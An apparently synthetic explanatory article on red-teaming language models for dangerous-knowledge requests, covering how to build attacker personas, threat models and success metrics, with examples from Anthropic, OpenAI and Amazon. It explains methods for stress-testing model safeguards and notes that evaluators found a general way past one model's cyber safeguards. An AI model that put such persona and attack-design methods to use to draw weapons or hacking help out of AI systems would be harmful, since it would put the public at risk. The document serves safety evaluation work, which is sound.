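# Designing test scenarios and attacker personas for red-teaming language models on dangerous-knowledge requests

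## What these tests measure and what a test case contains

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or break into other people's computers. A dangerous-knowledge request asks for information that could materially help someone cause serious harm. Developers train models to decline these requests, and many add filters that screen the conversation. In red-teaming, a tester checks whether these safeguards work by asking the model for help as an adversary would and recording the answer. The target model is the model under test, together with its settings and safeguards.

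The evaluator has to invent an attacker because no real one takes part. They decide who is asking, what that person wants, what the person types first, how hard the case should be and which answers count as a failure. A scenario is one complete set of these choices. Different choices can make the same model look much safer or less safe.

Most of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Anthropic also uses crowd workers for adversarial testing and consults outside experts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the model's cyber abilities. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluated OpenAI's models for cyber and chemical-biological capabilities, according to OpenAI's statement *OpenAI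 partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). University groups publish many of the attack methods and prompt sets that all these testers use.

The results help a company decide whether to release a model and with which protections. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 reaches CB-1, and treated it as if it did. The protections it applied include real-time classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen) and security against theft of the model. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 does not reach CB-2.

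Other developers tie tests to decisions differently. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) combined automated tests with independent studies of human participants to determine whether the model counts as safe on Amazon's CBRN threshold. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into a green zone for routine deployment, a yellow zone for controlled deployment with stronger mitigations, and a red zone in which development or deployment must stop. Developers can also grant partial access. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI planned to open its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first.

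The current form of red-teaming is only a few years old. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to hold free-form conversations with an assistant and make it behave badly. They collected 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four turns long. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and each worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the data largely reflect what those 50 people thought of trying. Other researchers were already using language models to write attacks, and papers on automated attacks soon multiplied. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that this literature used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, whose results could not be meaningfully compared. They offered a standard set of 510 harmful behaviours and ran 18 attack methods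 against 33 models and defences. Since 2025, researchers have returned to long conversations, now with a model as the attacker. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for finding bad behaviour in general, a tester model (called the "auditor") works from a short written brief, talks with the target model over many turns and adapts to its replies. Another model then scores the transcript, and cooperation with misuse is only one of the things it scores. Anthropic's pilot used 111 briefs on 14 models.

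### What a model knows and what it will tell

The term "CBRN evaluation" covers two different tests. One measures whether the model has the knowledge, usually with an exam. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a 322-question exam on practical laboratory know-how, written by PhD-level virologists. The other test checks whether the model will share its knowledge with someone who should not have it. Scenarios with invented askers are used mainly for this second test.

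Shanghai AI Lab ran both kinds of test on the same models in July 2025, and two models with similar knowledge refused at very different rates. On 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, DeepSeek-V3 answered 84.4% correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 87.1%. Two human experts had scored 60.5%. On 600 requests that the models ought to refuse, DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 95.6%. These figures are of little use for judging current systems, because the models date from mid-2025 and the next edition of the lab's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), does not cover biology and chemistry. The distinction between knowledge and willingness to answer still applies to newer models.

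In the same data, willingness varies with the model's settings and the wording of the request. With its extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept almost all of its knowledge score (86.3%), but its refusals fell to 67.9%. This is why the settings count as part of the target model. Llama 3.1 405B refused all of a set of openly harmful questions but only 57.4% of the more sophisticated requests, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 42.1% of the open questions and 64.6% of the sophisticated ones. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on which set an evaluator uses.

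If a model declines half the questions on a capability test, its score will be low even if it knows the answers. Developers can get round this by testing a version without any safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI measured what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do in simulated attacks and evaluated its safeguards separately.

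A model that has dangerous knowledge and shares it may still not help the asker much, if they could have found the same material in a library or cannot carry out the instructions. Uplift is the help a model gives an actor beyond what that actor could get without it. Trials with human participants measure uplift most directly, but they are slow and expensive, and Anthropic may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier. A scenario test cannot replace these trials, because it shows only whether the model gave the information, and the evaluator then has to argue that this would lead to harm.

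### Finding a failure, estimating a rate, comparing models

Evaluators run scenarios for three purposes, and a design that suits one of them can be useless for another.

Sometimes the purpose of red-teaming is to find out whether a failure exists, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call an "existence proof". Testers can do anything that helps the search, such as following hunches, retrying, and concentrating on the topics where they expect trouble. When UK AISI's experts tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, they found one general way past them that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. A single finding like that is enough to show a developer that something needs repair, but it doesn't show how often ordinary misuse would succeed.

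Finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding one, because rare failures are easy to miss. If a model fails in 1% of conversations, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it fails in one conversation out of 10,000, the same number of attempts has only about a 3% chance.

Estimating how often failures occur takes more discipline. The evaluator has to define the population of requests the rate refers to, draw scenarios that represent it, fix the number of attempts beforehand, and count the unsuccessful attempts. Failures from an existence search can't be used for this estimate because they were selected for having worked. In a hypothetical test where 10 of 200 scenarios end in failure, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. The interval accounts for chance variation in which scenarios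 were drawn, but not for the possibility that the scenarios don't represent the population.

To compare two models, an evaluator needs the same scenarios, number of attempts and standard of judgement for both, since a difference in any of these can produce a gap where the models do not differ. The scenarios need not closely mirror real use. Anthropic considers Petri's scores generally informative as relative values but rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the briefs do not try to provoke the behaviour in question. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenging requests from real traffic and human red-teamers, and reported that Astra gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals. Because the requests were challenging, the result supports a claim about which model is safer on hard cases, but not an estimate of what share of everyday conversations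 goes wrong.

One test programme often serves several purposes. For Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming and also repeated attacks that had worked in earlier testing periods, to make sure they no longer did. Repeating those attacks is a sensible way to check fixes, but they would be a poor sample for estimating how often attacks succeed, because the developer has already seen them and worked against them.

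### The parts of a scenario

The table shows the parts of one invented scenario. "Topic 1" stands for a hazardous process with steps A, B and so on.

| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The character who asks | A person with a first degree in a neighbouring subject, working alone |
| Context seed | The short brief from which the situation and the conversation grow | The persona has finished step A of topic 1 and cannot get step B to work |
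| Opening message | The first thing the persona says to the target model | A question about topic 1 in everyday language |
| Difficulty tier | A band of scenarios that are about equally hard for the target model to handle correctly | Tier 2 of 3 |
| Turn limit | How long the conversation may run | Eight messages from the persona |
| Success criteria | What counts as the attacker getting what they wanted | A correct and specific account of step B |

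Each persona is based on an attacker profile, which lists the attacker's assumed skills, knowledge, money, time and organisation. Many personas can share one profile. A human or a tester model plays the persona and writes its messages. A judge, also a human or a model, reads the conversation and decides whether it meets the success criteria, where "success" always means the attacker's success.

Published work is weakest in its success criteria. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, 23 gave no definition of harm, and only five developed their own. Many of the rest adopted the criterion from an earlier dataset or a ready-made classifier. Such criteria tend to conflate two questions that Wan and colleagues separate, which are whether the model did what the request asked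 and whether the output could cause harm. In the example, if the target model confidently gives a wrong account of step B, it has complied but has not helped the attacker. When Wan and colleagues labelled answers themselves, they counted compliance alone as success for weapons and hacking requests, even where the steps would not work, but required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news. Other evaluators could reasonably choose differently for topic 1, particularly if they want to measure uplift, but they have to choose a criterion before they start counting.

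A harmful scenario also needs a benign control, which is a legitimate request that matches it as closely as possible. For instance, the same persona might ask in the same tone about a harmless process that also has a step B. Without a control, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that the version of their assistant that was hardest to attack tended to be harmless by being evasive. Amazon included both safe and dangerous queries in one of its test sets, which pairs images with 105 chemicals that experts had sorted into dangerous, safe and contested. The experts wrote accurate answers for the safe queries and refusal criteria for the dangerous ones.

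The evaluator should record the target model's settings alongside the scenario, although they are not part of it. Anthropic observed that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its consumer website, where every conversation starts with a system prompt containing safety instructions, than through the API without that prompt. If the settings aren't recorded, readers can't tell which setup a result describes.

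### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met, under a stated rule for counting attempts. In the example, the goal is an account of step B. The counting rule matters because models' answers vary somewhat at random, and testers usually run the same goal more than once.

In an invented example, a persona pursues ten goals in three conversations each. It succeeds in all three conversations for one goal, in one conversation for each of three others, and in none for the remaining six. Six of the 30 conversations succeed, a rate of 20%. If a goal counts as met when any of its conversations succeeds, four of the ten goals are met and the rate is 40%. If all three must succeed, only one goal is met and the rate is 10%.

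All three figures come from the same transcripts. The middle rule suits an attacker who can retry without limit, while the share of single conversations is more relevant to one who loses their account after the first suspicious exchange. Published definitions also differ on the unit. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of test cases that elicit the behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the figure describes goals, despite its name, because researchers first combine the attempts on each goal in some way and then report the share of goals met.

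### The threat model behind the number

In computer security, a threat model is a statement of who might cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this as a probabilistic threat model with three parts, (*s*, *D*, *C*).

The success criteria *s* form a function that takes a harmful request *P* and the response *R* and returns 1 if the response is of the kind that should never occur, and 0 otherwise. *D* is a probability distribution over harmful requests, in other words a list of the goals attackers might have with a weight for each. *C* stands for the conditions: the constraints, resources and information with which the attacker works. Once all three are fixed, there is a definite quantity to estimate. For a single attempt per goal it is

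α = Pr[*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1], with *P* drawn from *D*,

where *L*(*P*) is the response of the target model under the conditions *C*. Chouldechova and colleagues call α the attack success probability. The attack success rate is an estimate of α, in the way that a poll is an estimate of an election result.

Evaluators can only approximate *s* and *D*. They replace *s*, which can be thought of as an ideal expert's verdict, with a judge who makes mistakes. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses from two models to eight automated evaluators and got success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%, while their human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Evaluators replace *D* with a finite set of prompts, which may not represent what its creators had in mind. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, each meant to violate the usage policies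 of major providers. In the category for political activities, they found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a high success rate in that category is very weak evidence about safety.

The definition covers single prompts that an attacker rewrites, but it is intended for other kinds of red-teaming as well. It applies to conversations if *P* is the persona's goal and *L*(*P*) is the whole exchange. A scenario's success criteria are then the written form of *s*, and its turn limit is one of the conditions in *C*.

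The context seeds supply most of *D*. Each seed names a topic and a missing piece of knowledge, so it is one sample of the goals attackers might have, and the full set of seeds serves as the distribution. If 60 of 100 seeds concern topic 1, the test gives topic 1 a weight of 60%, even if nobody intended that. If a seed also describes the situation, such as which files or tools the target model can use, that part belongs to *C*.

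The persona belongs mainly to *C* because it sets the skill, money and time behind the request. It also affects *D*, since different people want different things. In Anthropic's thresholds, for example, CB-1 combines people of modest training with known weapons, and CB-2 combines a well-resourced team with novel weapons. An evaluator who switches between these personas without changing the goal may end up testing a person who isn't a concern.

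The opening message is also a test condition. It determines how much the target model can infer about the asker's purpose before its first response. If two scenarios have the same persona and goal and differ only in this message, the evaluator can attribute any difference in results beyond chance to the message, and learn something about how the model infers intent.

The difficulty tier describes how demanding a particular combination of goal and condition is, and the number of scenarios in each tier works as a set of weights on *D* and *C*. Changing these weights can affect the headline figure more than changing the model does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a target model fails in 2% of easy scenarios and 30% of hard ones. A test set with equal numbers of both gives an attack success rate of 16%. With nine easy scenarios for every hard one, the rate is 4.8%. Neither mixture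 is inherently correct, because nobody has a full count of the people who ask language models for dangerous knowledge, and the few who matter most have strong reasons to avoid being counted. The evaluator therefore has to decide which attackers the test should represent.

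## Deciding which attackers to represent

A judge needs to know who is asking, because that can determine which of two answers is worse. Suppose the target model explains in plain language what step B of topic 1 is for and why beginners usually get it wrong. A beginner could learn a lot from that answer, but a specialist would learn nothing. Suppose the model instead corrects one setting in a procedure that the specialist has already tried. The specialist may now be able to finish the work, but the beginner couldn't use the correction.

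OpenAI's risk tiers also depend on the asker, so the same instructions could fall into either of the first two tiers depending on who is able to act on them. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, the lowest CBRN tier covers models that give experts minor help, such as step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The second tier begins when a model gives "novice actors" meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

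### How developers describe attackers

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. The attackers described in these frameworks are a natural starting point for an evaluator. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the descriptions from twelve developers' frameworks, using the versions in force on 21 April 2026. It is a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, but it quotes the frameworks word for word with page numbers, so the survey is easy to check.

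In the table below, Anthropic's weapons wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, and OpenAI's comes from its governance framework. The rest comes from Zhang's survey.

| Developer | Attackers for CBRN weapons | Attackers for offensive cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; a "well-resourced team" | None described |
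| OpenAI | "Novice actors"; "an expert" | "Small organizations" |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled actor"; an expert with PhD-level education | From a "low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| Meta | From "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" to "a group with extensive resources" | None directly; the framework refers to what expert teams would need a month or more to find |
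| Amazon | "A non-subject matter expert" | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with an undergraduate's understanding |

Some of these descriptions specify education precisely enough for an evaluator to write a persona, but most don't specify money, time or the number of people. Microsoft and Google DeepMind write of "well-resourced" attackers without giving a sum, and OpenAI refers to a small organization without giving its size. Magic, a company that develops coding models, was much more specific in 2024, describing a malicious person at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of misuse.

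In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example of a "well-resourced team": a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international universities. The same table refers to "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" without an example. Anthropic's descriptions have changed several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026, the policy referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and three months later it described the team as "well-resourced". The adjectives alone don't show whether Anthropic now has a richer attacker in mind. The protections it developed for the lower threshold are primarily aimed at attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

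Two OpenAI documents describe different attackers. Zhang found "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" in the cyber parts of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, whereas the governance framework describes small organizations. These descriptions may soon change again, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

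Two developers can also agree on the attacker but make different assumptions about the tools that attacker already has. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models are those from 2023. An attacker who already has a 2023 chatbot gains less from a new model than one who has none, so the later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous.

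Several developers promise realistic tests in the same documents. Microsoft, for example, wants testing effort to reflect attackers' resources. Zhang objects that realism depends on the actor, and that outsiders can't check it until the developer says which actor it means. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found a related gap when they scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or the causal steps that lead to harm, and no company gave probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios. An evaluator would need these to decide how much weight to give each attacker.

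Both reviews, however, cover only what companies publish, and a company may have detailed attacker profiles in its internal test plans. It may also have good reason to keep them private, since an attacker could use them to work out what the company hasn't tested. This is a reason to withhold some details, but it hardly justifies leaving out whether "well-resourced" means $50,000 or $50 million.

### Splitting the attacker into attributes

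Labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" suggest a single scale from weak to strong. RAND, an American research organization, published a more careful scale of this kind in 2024. Its five levels of operational capacity, as Zhang summarizes them, are:

1. Amateur attempts.
2. Professional opportunistic efforts, such as one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.
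3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

RAND designed the levels to assess who might steal a model's weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. They also suit some cyber scenarios, but they are a poor guide to chemical or biological misuse, because a biologist with a doctorate and no hacking skills would rank at the bottom. Google DeepMind uses this difference in its framework, arguing that the people whom a model would help most with CBRN weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at RAND's third level.

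Zhang instead rates each attacker separately on six attributes. These ratings make up the attacker's profile, so two attackers with the same average can have quite different profiles.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts existing chatbots | Runs own copy of a model | Builds software and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Extends what the field thinks possible |
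| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows concepts, can follow a protocol | Has some specific expertise, can plan | Carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | One to four people doing everything | About 4 to 12, informal leadership | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institution |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
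| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Infrastructure means what the attacker already has, and financial capacity means what they could still buy. The distinction matters for a graduate student who can use a well-equipped university laboratory but has no savings.

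Zhang drew the money and time tiers from data on real attacks. A study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than the equivalent of $50,000 today. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the chemical weapons programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. For time, Zhang combined two kinds of data. Of 272 American terrorism cases, about 5% took less than a day to plan and 98% took less than three years. Intruders in computer networks went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that planning time and time in a network measure different phases of an attack. The network data is especially weak evidence about patience, since it depends on how quickly the defenders find the intruder.

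The taxonomy leaves out motive because Zhang set out to classify capacities, so an evaluator has to add the attacker's goal separately. Someone who wants money and someone who wants mass casualties can have the same six ratings, yet they would ask a model for different things and accept different risks of arrest.

Which technical tiers are realistic also depends on the target model. Tier 4 is realistic for an open-weight model because people can download it, run it on their own computers and train its refusals away. They normally cannot do this to a model they can reach only through a company's website. The same person may therefore have more options against an open model than a closed one, and an evaluator comparing the two should state whether the test allows for those options.

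### From a profile to test settings

Zhang uses two invented attackers as examples. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a shared university laboratory, and has pursued the goal for several months. The other is a group of five criminals who want quick money. They have $50,000 to $1 million, commercially available hacking tools and less than a week, and they know little about their target.

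The researcher already knows the field and mostly needs help with planning, so Zhang would test planning tasks. The criminals need facts about the target and particular methods, and Zhang would give them several continuous sessions. The table below turns the two profiles into settings, with invented numbers.

| Setting | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Step C of topic 1 | Step A of topic 2, in offensive cyber |
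| Knowledge at the start | Steps A and B | General concepts, nothing about the target |
| Access to the model | One account on the consumer website | Programming interface, with software that handles many requests |
| Tools | Web search | Web search, code execution and a simulated network |
| Attempts per goal | 5 | 100 |
| Time | Ten short sessions that represent three months | Long sessions over five days, with shared notes |

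The knowledge row matters because if the tester has to start at step A and the model refuses there, the test never reaches the step where this researcher would need help. Zhang suggests giving the tester the results of the earlier steps as prepared subtasks.

The number of attempts can change the headline result even when the model is equally safe on each attempt. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting the information, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts and about 87% in 100. An evaluator who reports only one of these percentages is mostly reporting an assumption about how many times the attacker will try.

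In practice the attempts are rarely independent. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one, which lowers the chance that any of the 100 attempts succeeds. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than these figures suggest. The evaluator should also count only as many attempts as an attacker with that profile could make before the developer closes the account, or state that the test does not model account bans.

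An attacker's budget matters most when a model works alone on a task for a long time. UK AISI has found that models solve more cyber tasks when they are allowed to generate more text, which costs more. Zhang concludes that tests with small budgets have underestimated what attackers could do with a model's help. A larger budget would change very little for the lone researcher, who types a few questions into a chatbot.

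Zhang's own examples show that the ratings need a second rater. The researcher has "minimal experience" with AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits tier 1 for technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns tier 2, which is for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure but get tier 3, which is for attackers who own and control it. An evaluator who relied on the researcher's rating would give that persona the wrong kind of access. Two people could rate each profile independently from its description and settle any disagreements before the test begins.

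### A study with a fixed attacker

Amazon's phrase "a non-subject matter expert" leaves unclear who qualifies. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) turned it into admission rules for a study with human participants. The researchers, from Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights, wanted to know whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan attacks better than public tools did.

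Amazon's study limited participants' prior knowledge differently for each field. Participants in the chemical part needed at least one completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. A chemistry graduate fits Anthropic's lower threshold but is too expert for Amazon's chemical study, so the two companies' results about "novices" may concern people with different levels of expertise.

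Gupta and colleagues excluded people without any training because they could not turn a model's instructions into action. They excluded experts partly because a model would not newly enable them, which is a fair point given the question in Amazon's framework. They also reasoned that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. This is less convincing in a study with a control group, where experts would raise the scores with and without the model. If experts gain little from the model, including them would reduce the average effect.

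The study assigned each of its 527 participants to one of the four CBRN fields. Each participant received a scenario with a fixed goal and budget, and a profile of about one page describing the attacker's life, radicalization and motives. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios had a lone attacker with $7,500. The nuclear scenario had a smuggler with $75,000, because the researchers thought the lone attacker's ideology did not fit nuclear weapons. The profiles were meant to help participants see the task from the attacker's side. A persona serves the same purpose when a tester model asks the questions.

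In each field, one group spent a day planning with only a search engine, then revised its plans on a second day with the model. Another group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model scored each stage of the plans for technical quality and chances of succeeding undetected.

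The model counted as giving material uplift in a field only if a score rose by at least 10% of its range, the rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and this held for new plans as well as revised ones. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field, where the model clearly improved the technical quality of new plans. In response, Amazon added training data and updated its content filter. In a second round of tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

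The chemical results show why the rule compares people with and without the model. Experts rated 69% of the sampled chemistry instruction as at least equal to an expert's teaching, the highest share of any field, but found that the model did not measurably improve the technical quality of plans made by people of this skill who had a search engine. A test that looked only at the model's answers would have raised concern about chemistry.

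Gupta and colleagues conclude that uplift depends on the field, but their nuclear scenario also had a different attacker, ten times the budget and a different task, which was to obtain and transport material. Any of these could explain a difference in the results. The other three scenarios are easier to compare because they share an attacker and a budget, although their participants came from different courses.

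Another weakness is that the attacker in the story could prepare for months, while the participants had six hours on the first day. The researchers asked the experts not to mark down brief notes if the participant could probably have filled in the details. This corrects for the lack of time to write, but not for the lack of time to learn, check and try again.

### Most likely, most harmful or most helped

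Zhang's table allows 12,500 profiles (5⁵ × 4). Many are implausible, such as an institution with a hundred members and $900, but the rest are still far too many to test. The evaluator could choose the attackers most likely to appear, those who could do the most harm, or those the model would help most.

A small calculation shows how these differ. For a given profile, let *N* be the number of attackers, *p* their chance of success without the model, *q* their chance with it, and *h* the harm from one success. The harm that the model adds is

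*N* × (*q* − *p*) × *h*.

All the numbers in the next table are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Profile | *N* | *p* | *q* | *h* | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 10 | 1 |
| Partly trained person | 20 | 1% | 4% | 100 | 60 |
| Expert team | 1 | 20% | 22% | 1,000 | 20 |

Novices are the most likely attackers, the expert team is the most harmful, and the partly trained people gain the most from the model. In this example, the partly trained people also account for most of the added harm. But if the model raised the expert team's chance of success to 27% instead of 22%, the team would add 70 units of harm and rank first. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to rule out either case.

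Choosing the most likely attackers makes sense for an evaluator who wants to estimate how often a model gives dangerous information in ordinary use. But most of the failures would then involve people who could not carry out the instructions, and a low average failure rate could hide a serious weakness against the few who could.

Representing the most harmful attackers makes sense when a single success would be catastrophic, but a commercial chatbot's refusal rate is a poor measure of the danger from a state programme. Such a programme may already employ the specialists whose knowledge the model would replace, and it can run an open-weight model where no company sees the questions. An exception is the novel weapon in Anthropic's higher threshold, for which even a rich team would struggle to find the right people.

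Developers' thresholds mostly concern the attackers who gain the most from a model's help. Gupta and colleagues place these attackers between people who can't use the help and people who don't need it. This is plausible for known weapons, and OpenAI's second CBRN tier rests on a similar idea. For novel threats, OpenAI's third tier refers to an expert, so which group gains the most may depend on the attacker's goal.

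Evaluators have to choose which attackers to represent before they know which ones the model helps most. They can start with a pilot that changes one attribute at a time. For example, the pilot can raise domain knowledge from tier 1 to tier 4 while keeping the goal, tools and number of attempts the same. At each tier, experts judge whether the answers would have moved that person forward. If the gains are greatest at tier 3, the main test should have more scenarios there. If the gains are still rising at tier 4, the pilot should have included people with more knowledge.

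For a release decision, the most defensible set of attackers starts with the one described in the developer's threshold and adds similar profiles where the wording is vague. If "basic technical background" could mean one course or a whole degree, the test should include both. The set should include a highly capable team when the decision also concerns novel weapons. The results for each profile should stay separate, because averaging them requires weights like those in the invented table.

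Some tests don't need this much detail. In its general safety work, MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, divides users into typical, malicious and vulnerable. This is enough to check that a model treats a curious student differently from someone who announces a harmful purpose, and the typical user is a useful basis for benign controls. For dangerous knowledge, the malicious category is too broad because it puts a novice with a chatbot in the same group as a team with millions of dollars. The vulnerable category mainly concerns people who might themselves be harmed, which is a different problem.

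### Checking the choice against real cases

Evaluators can use records of past attacks to check whether a profile resembles a real attacker. The lone attacker's $7,500 in Amazon's study, for instance, is well within the range of the 40 European plots. Typical cases are not enough, though, because an evaluator who sampled attackers by frequency would almost never include a group like Aum Shinrikyo, with its $69 million.

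Gupta and colleagues also used a database of CBRN plots by non-state attackers to decide what counts as a reliable plan. Of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 (55%) led to its use and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. Of the biological plots, 23 of 89 (26%) led to use, as did three of 42 radiological plots (7%). The researchers used these shares as thresholds and compared them with experts' estimates for plans made with the model. The experts estimated that the radiological plans had a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, which is above the threshold, and the biological plans a 7% chance, which is below it.

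Such comparisons need caution. With only three successes in 42 radiological plots, the 95% confidence interval for the historical rate runs from roughly 2.5% to 19%. The database also counts real-world attempts, whereas the experts judged plans on paper. Finally, the researchers applied this threshold only to plans made with the model. Exceeding it does not show that the model was responsible, because plans made with a search engine might have exceeded it too.

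Reports of actual misuse are more relevant, because they describe people who used a language model. Anthropic publishes such reports, including *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in August 2025. An evaluator can compare the people in them with the test profiles by looking at how many worked alone, how much they already knew, what software they had and how long they kept trying. If the reports repeatedly describe groups that connect a model to their own software, a test with only single users in a chat window leaves out that kind of attacker.

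These reports cover only people a company noticed and chose to write about. Careful attackers and users of open-weight models are likely to be missing, and reported cybercrime cases may outnumber biology cases simply because cybercrime is more common. A documented case is therefore a strong reason to add a profile to the test, but the lack of one is only a weak reason to leave a profile out.

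## Turning an attacker profile into a playable persona

A profile rates the lone researcher's knowledge, money and time, but the person playing the researcher also has to decide how to word the request for step C, how much to explain, and how to react if the model refuses. A persona settles these choices in advance. Without one, each player makes their own choices, and some of the difference between two results comes from the players.

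### Which details follow from the threat model

The table turns the lone researcher into a persona. The details are invented.

| Field | What should determine it | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The attacker's goal | Wants a working account of step C |
| Starting knowledge | Prior domain knowledge | Has completed steps A and B, doesn't know why step C fails |
| Occupation | Knowledge and infrastructure | Graduate researcher with access to a shared laboratory |
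| Vocabulary | Starting knowledge | Ordinary terms of the field, none that belong only to step C |
| Patience | Time horizon and access to the model | Ten short sessions over three simulated months |
| Reaction to refusal | Time, alternatives and skill with AI | Rewords the question once, then leaves until another day |
| Name, age, family, hobbies | The writer, who varies them | Anything plausible |

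The first six fields affect what the persona can ask, whether they understand the answer and how long they keep trying, so they should follow from the threat model. If a writer gives the researcher a specialist's vocabulary to improve the dialogue, this in effect raises the researcher's domain knowledge and makes the persona more dangerous than the person in the profile.

The persona's reaction to refusal is the hardest field to derive. Someone with three months and one account has time to wait, but the ratings don't show whether that person would wait, reword the question or give up. An evaluator without evidence on this can write one persona who gives up early and one who persists, and report the results for both.

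The writer also needs outside evidence for the persona's motive, since Zhang's six attributes don't include it. Gupta and colleagues based the one-page profiles in Amazon's study on types of real attackers. The writer can choose the remaining details, but they should differ between personas so that the result doesn't depend on one invented biography. The writer decides separately, when drafting the opening message, whether the persona mentions any of this to the target model.

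### What personas change in an automated search

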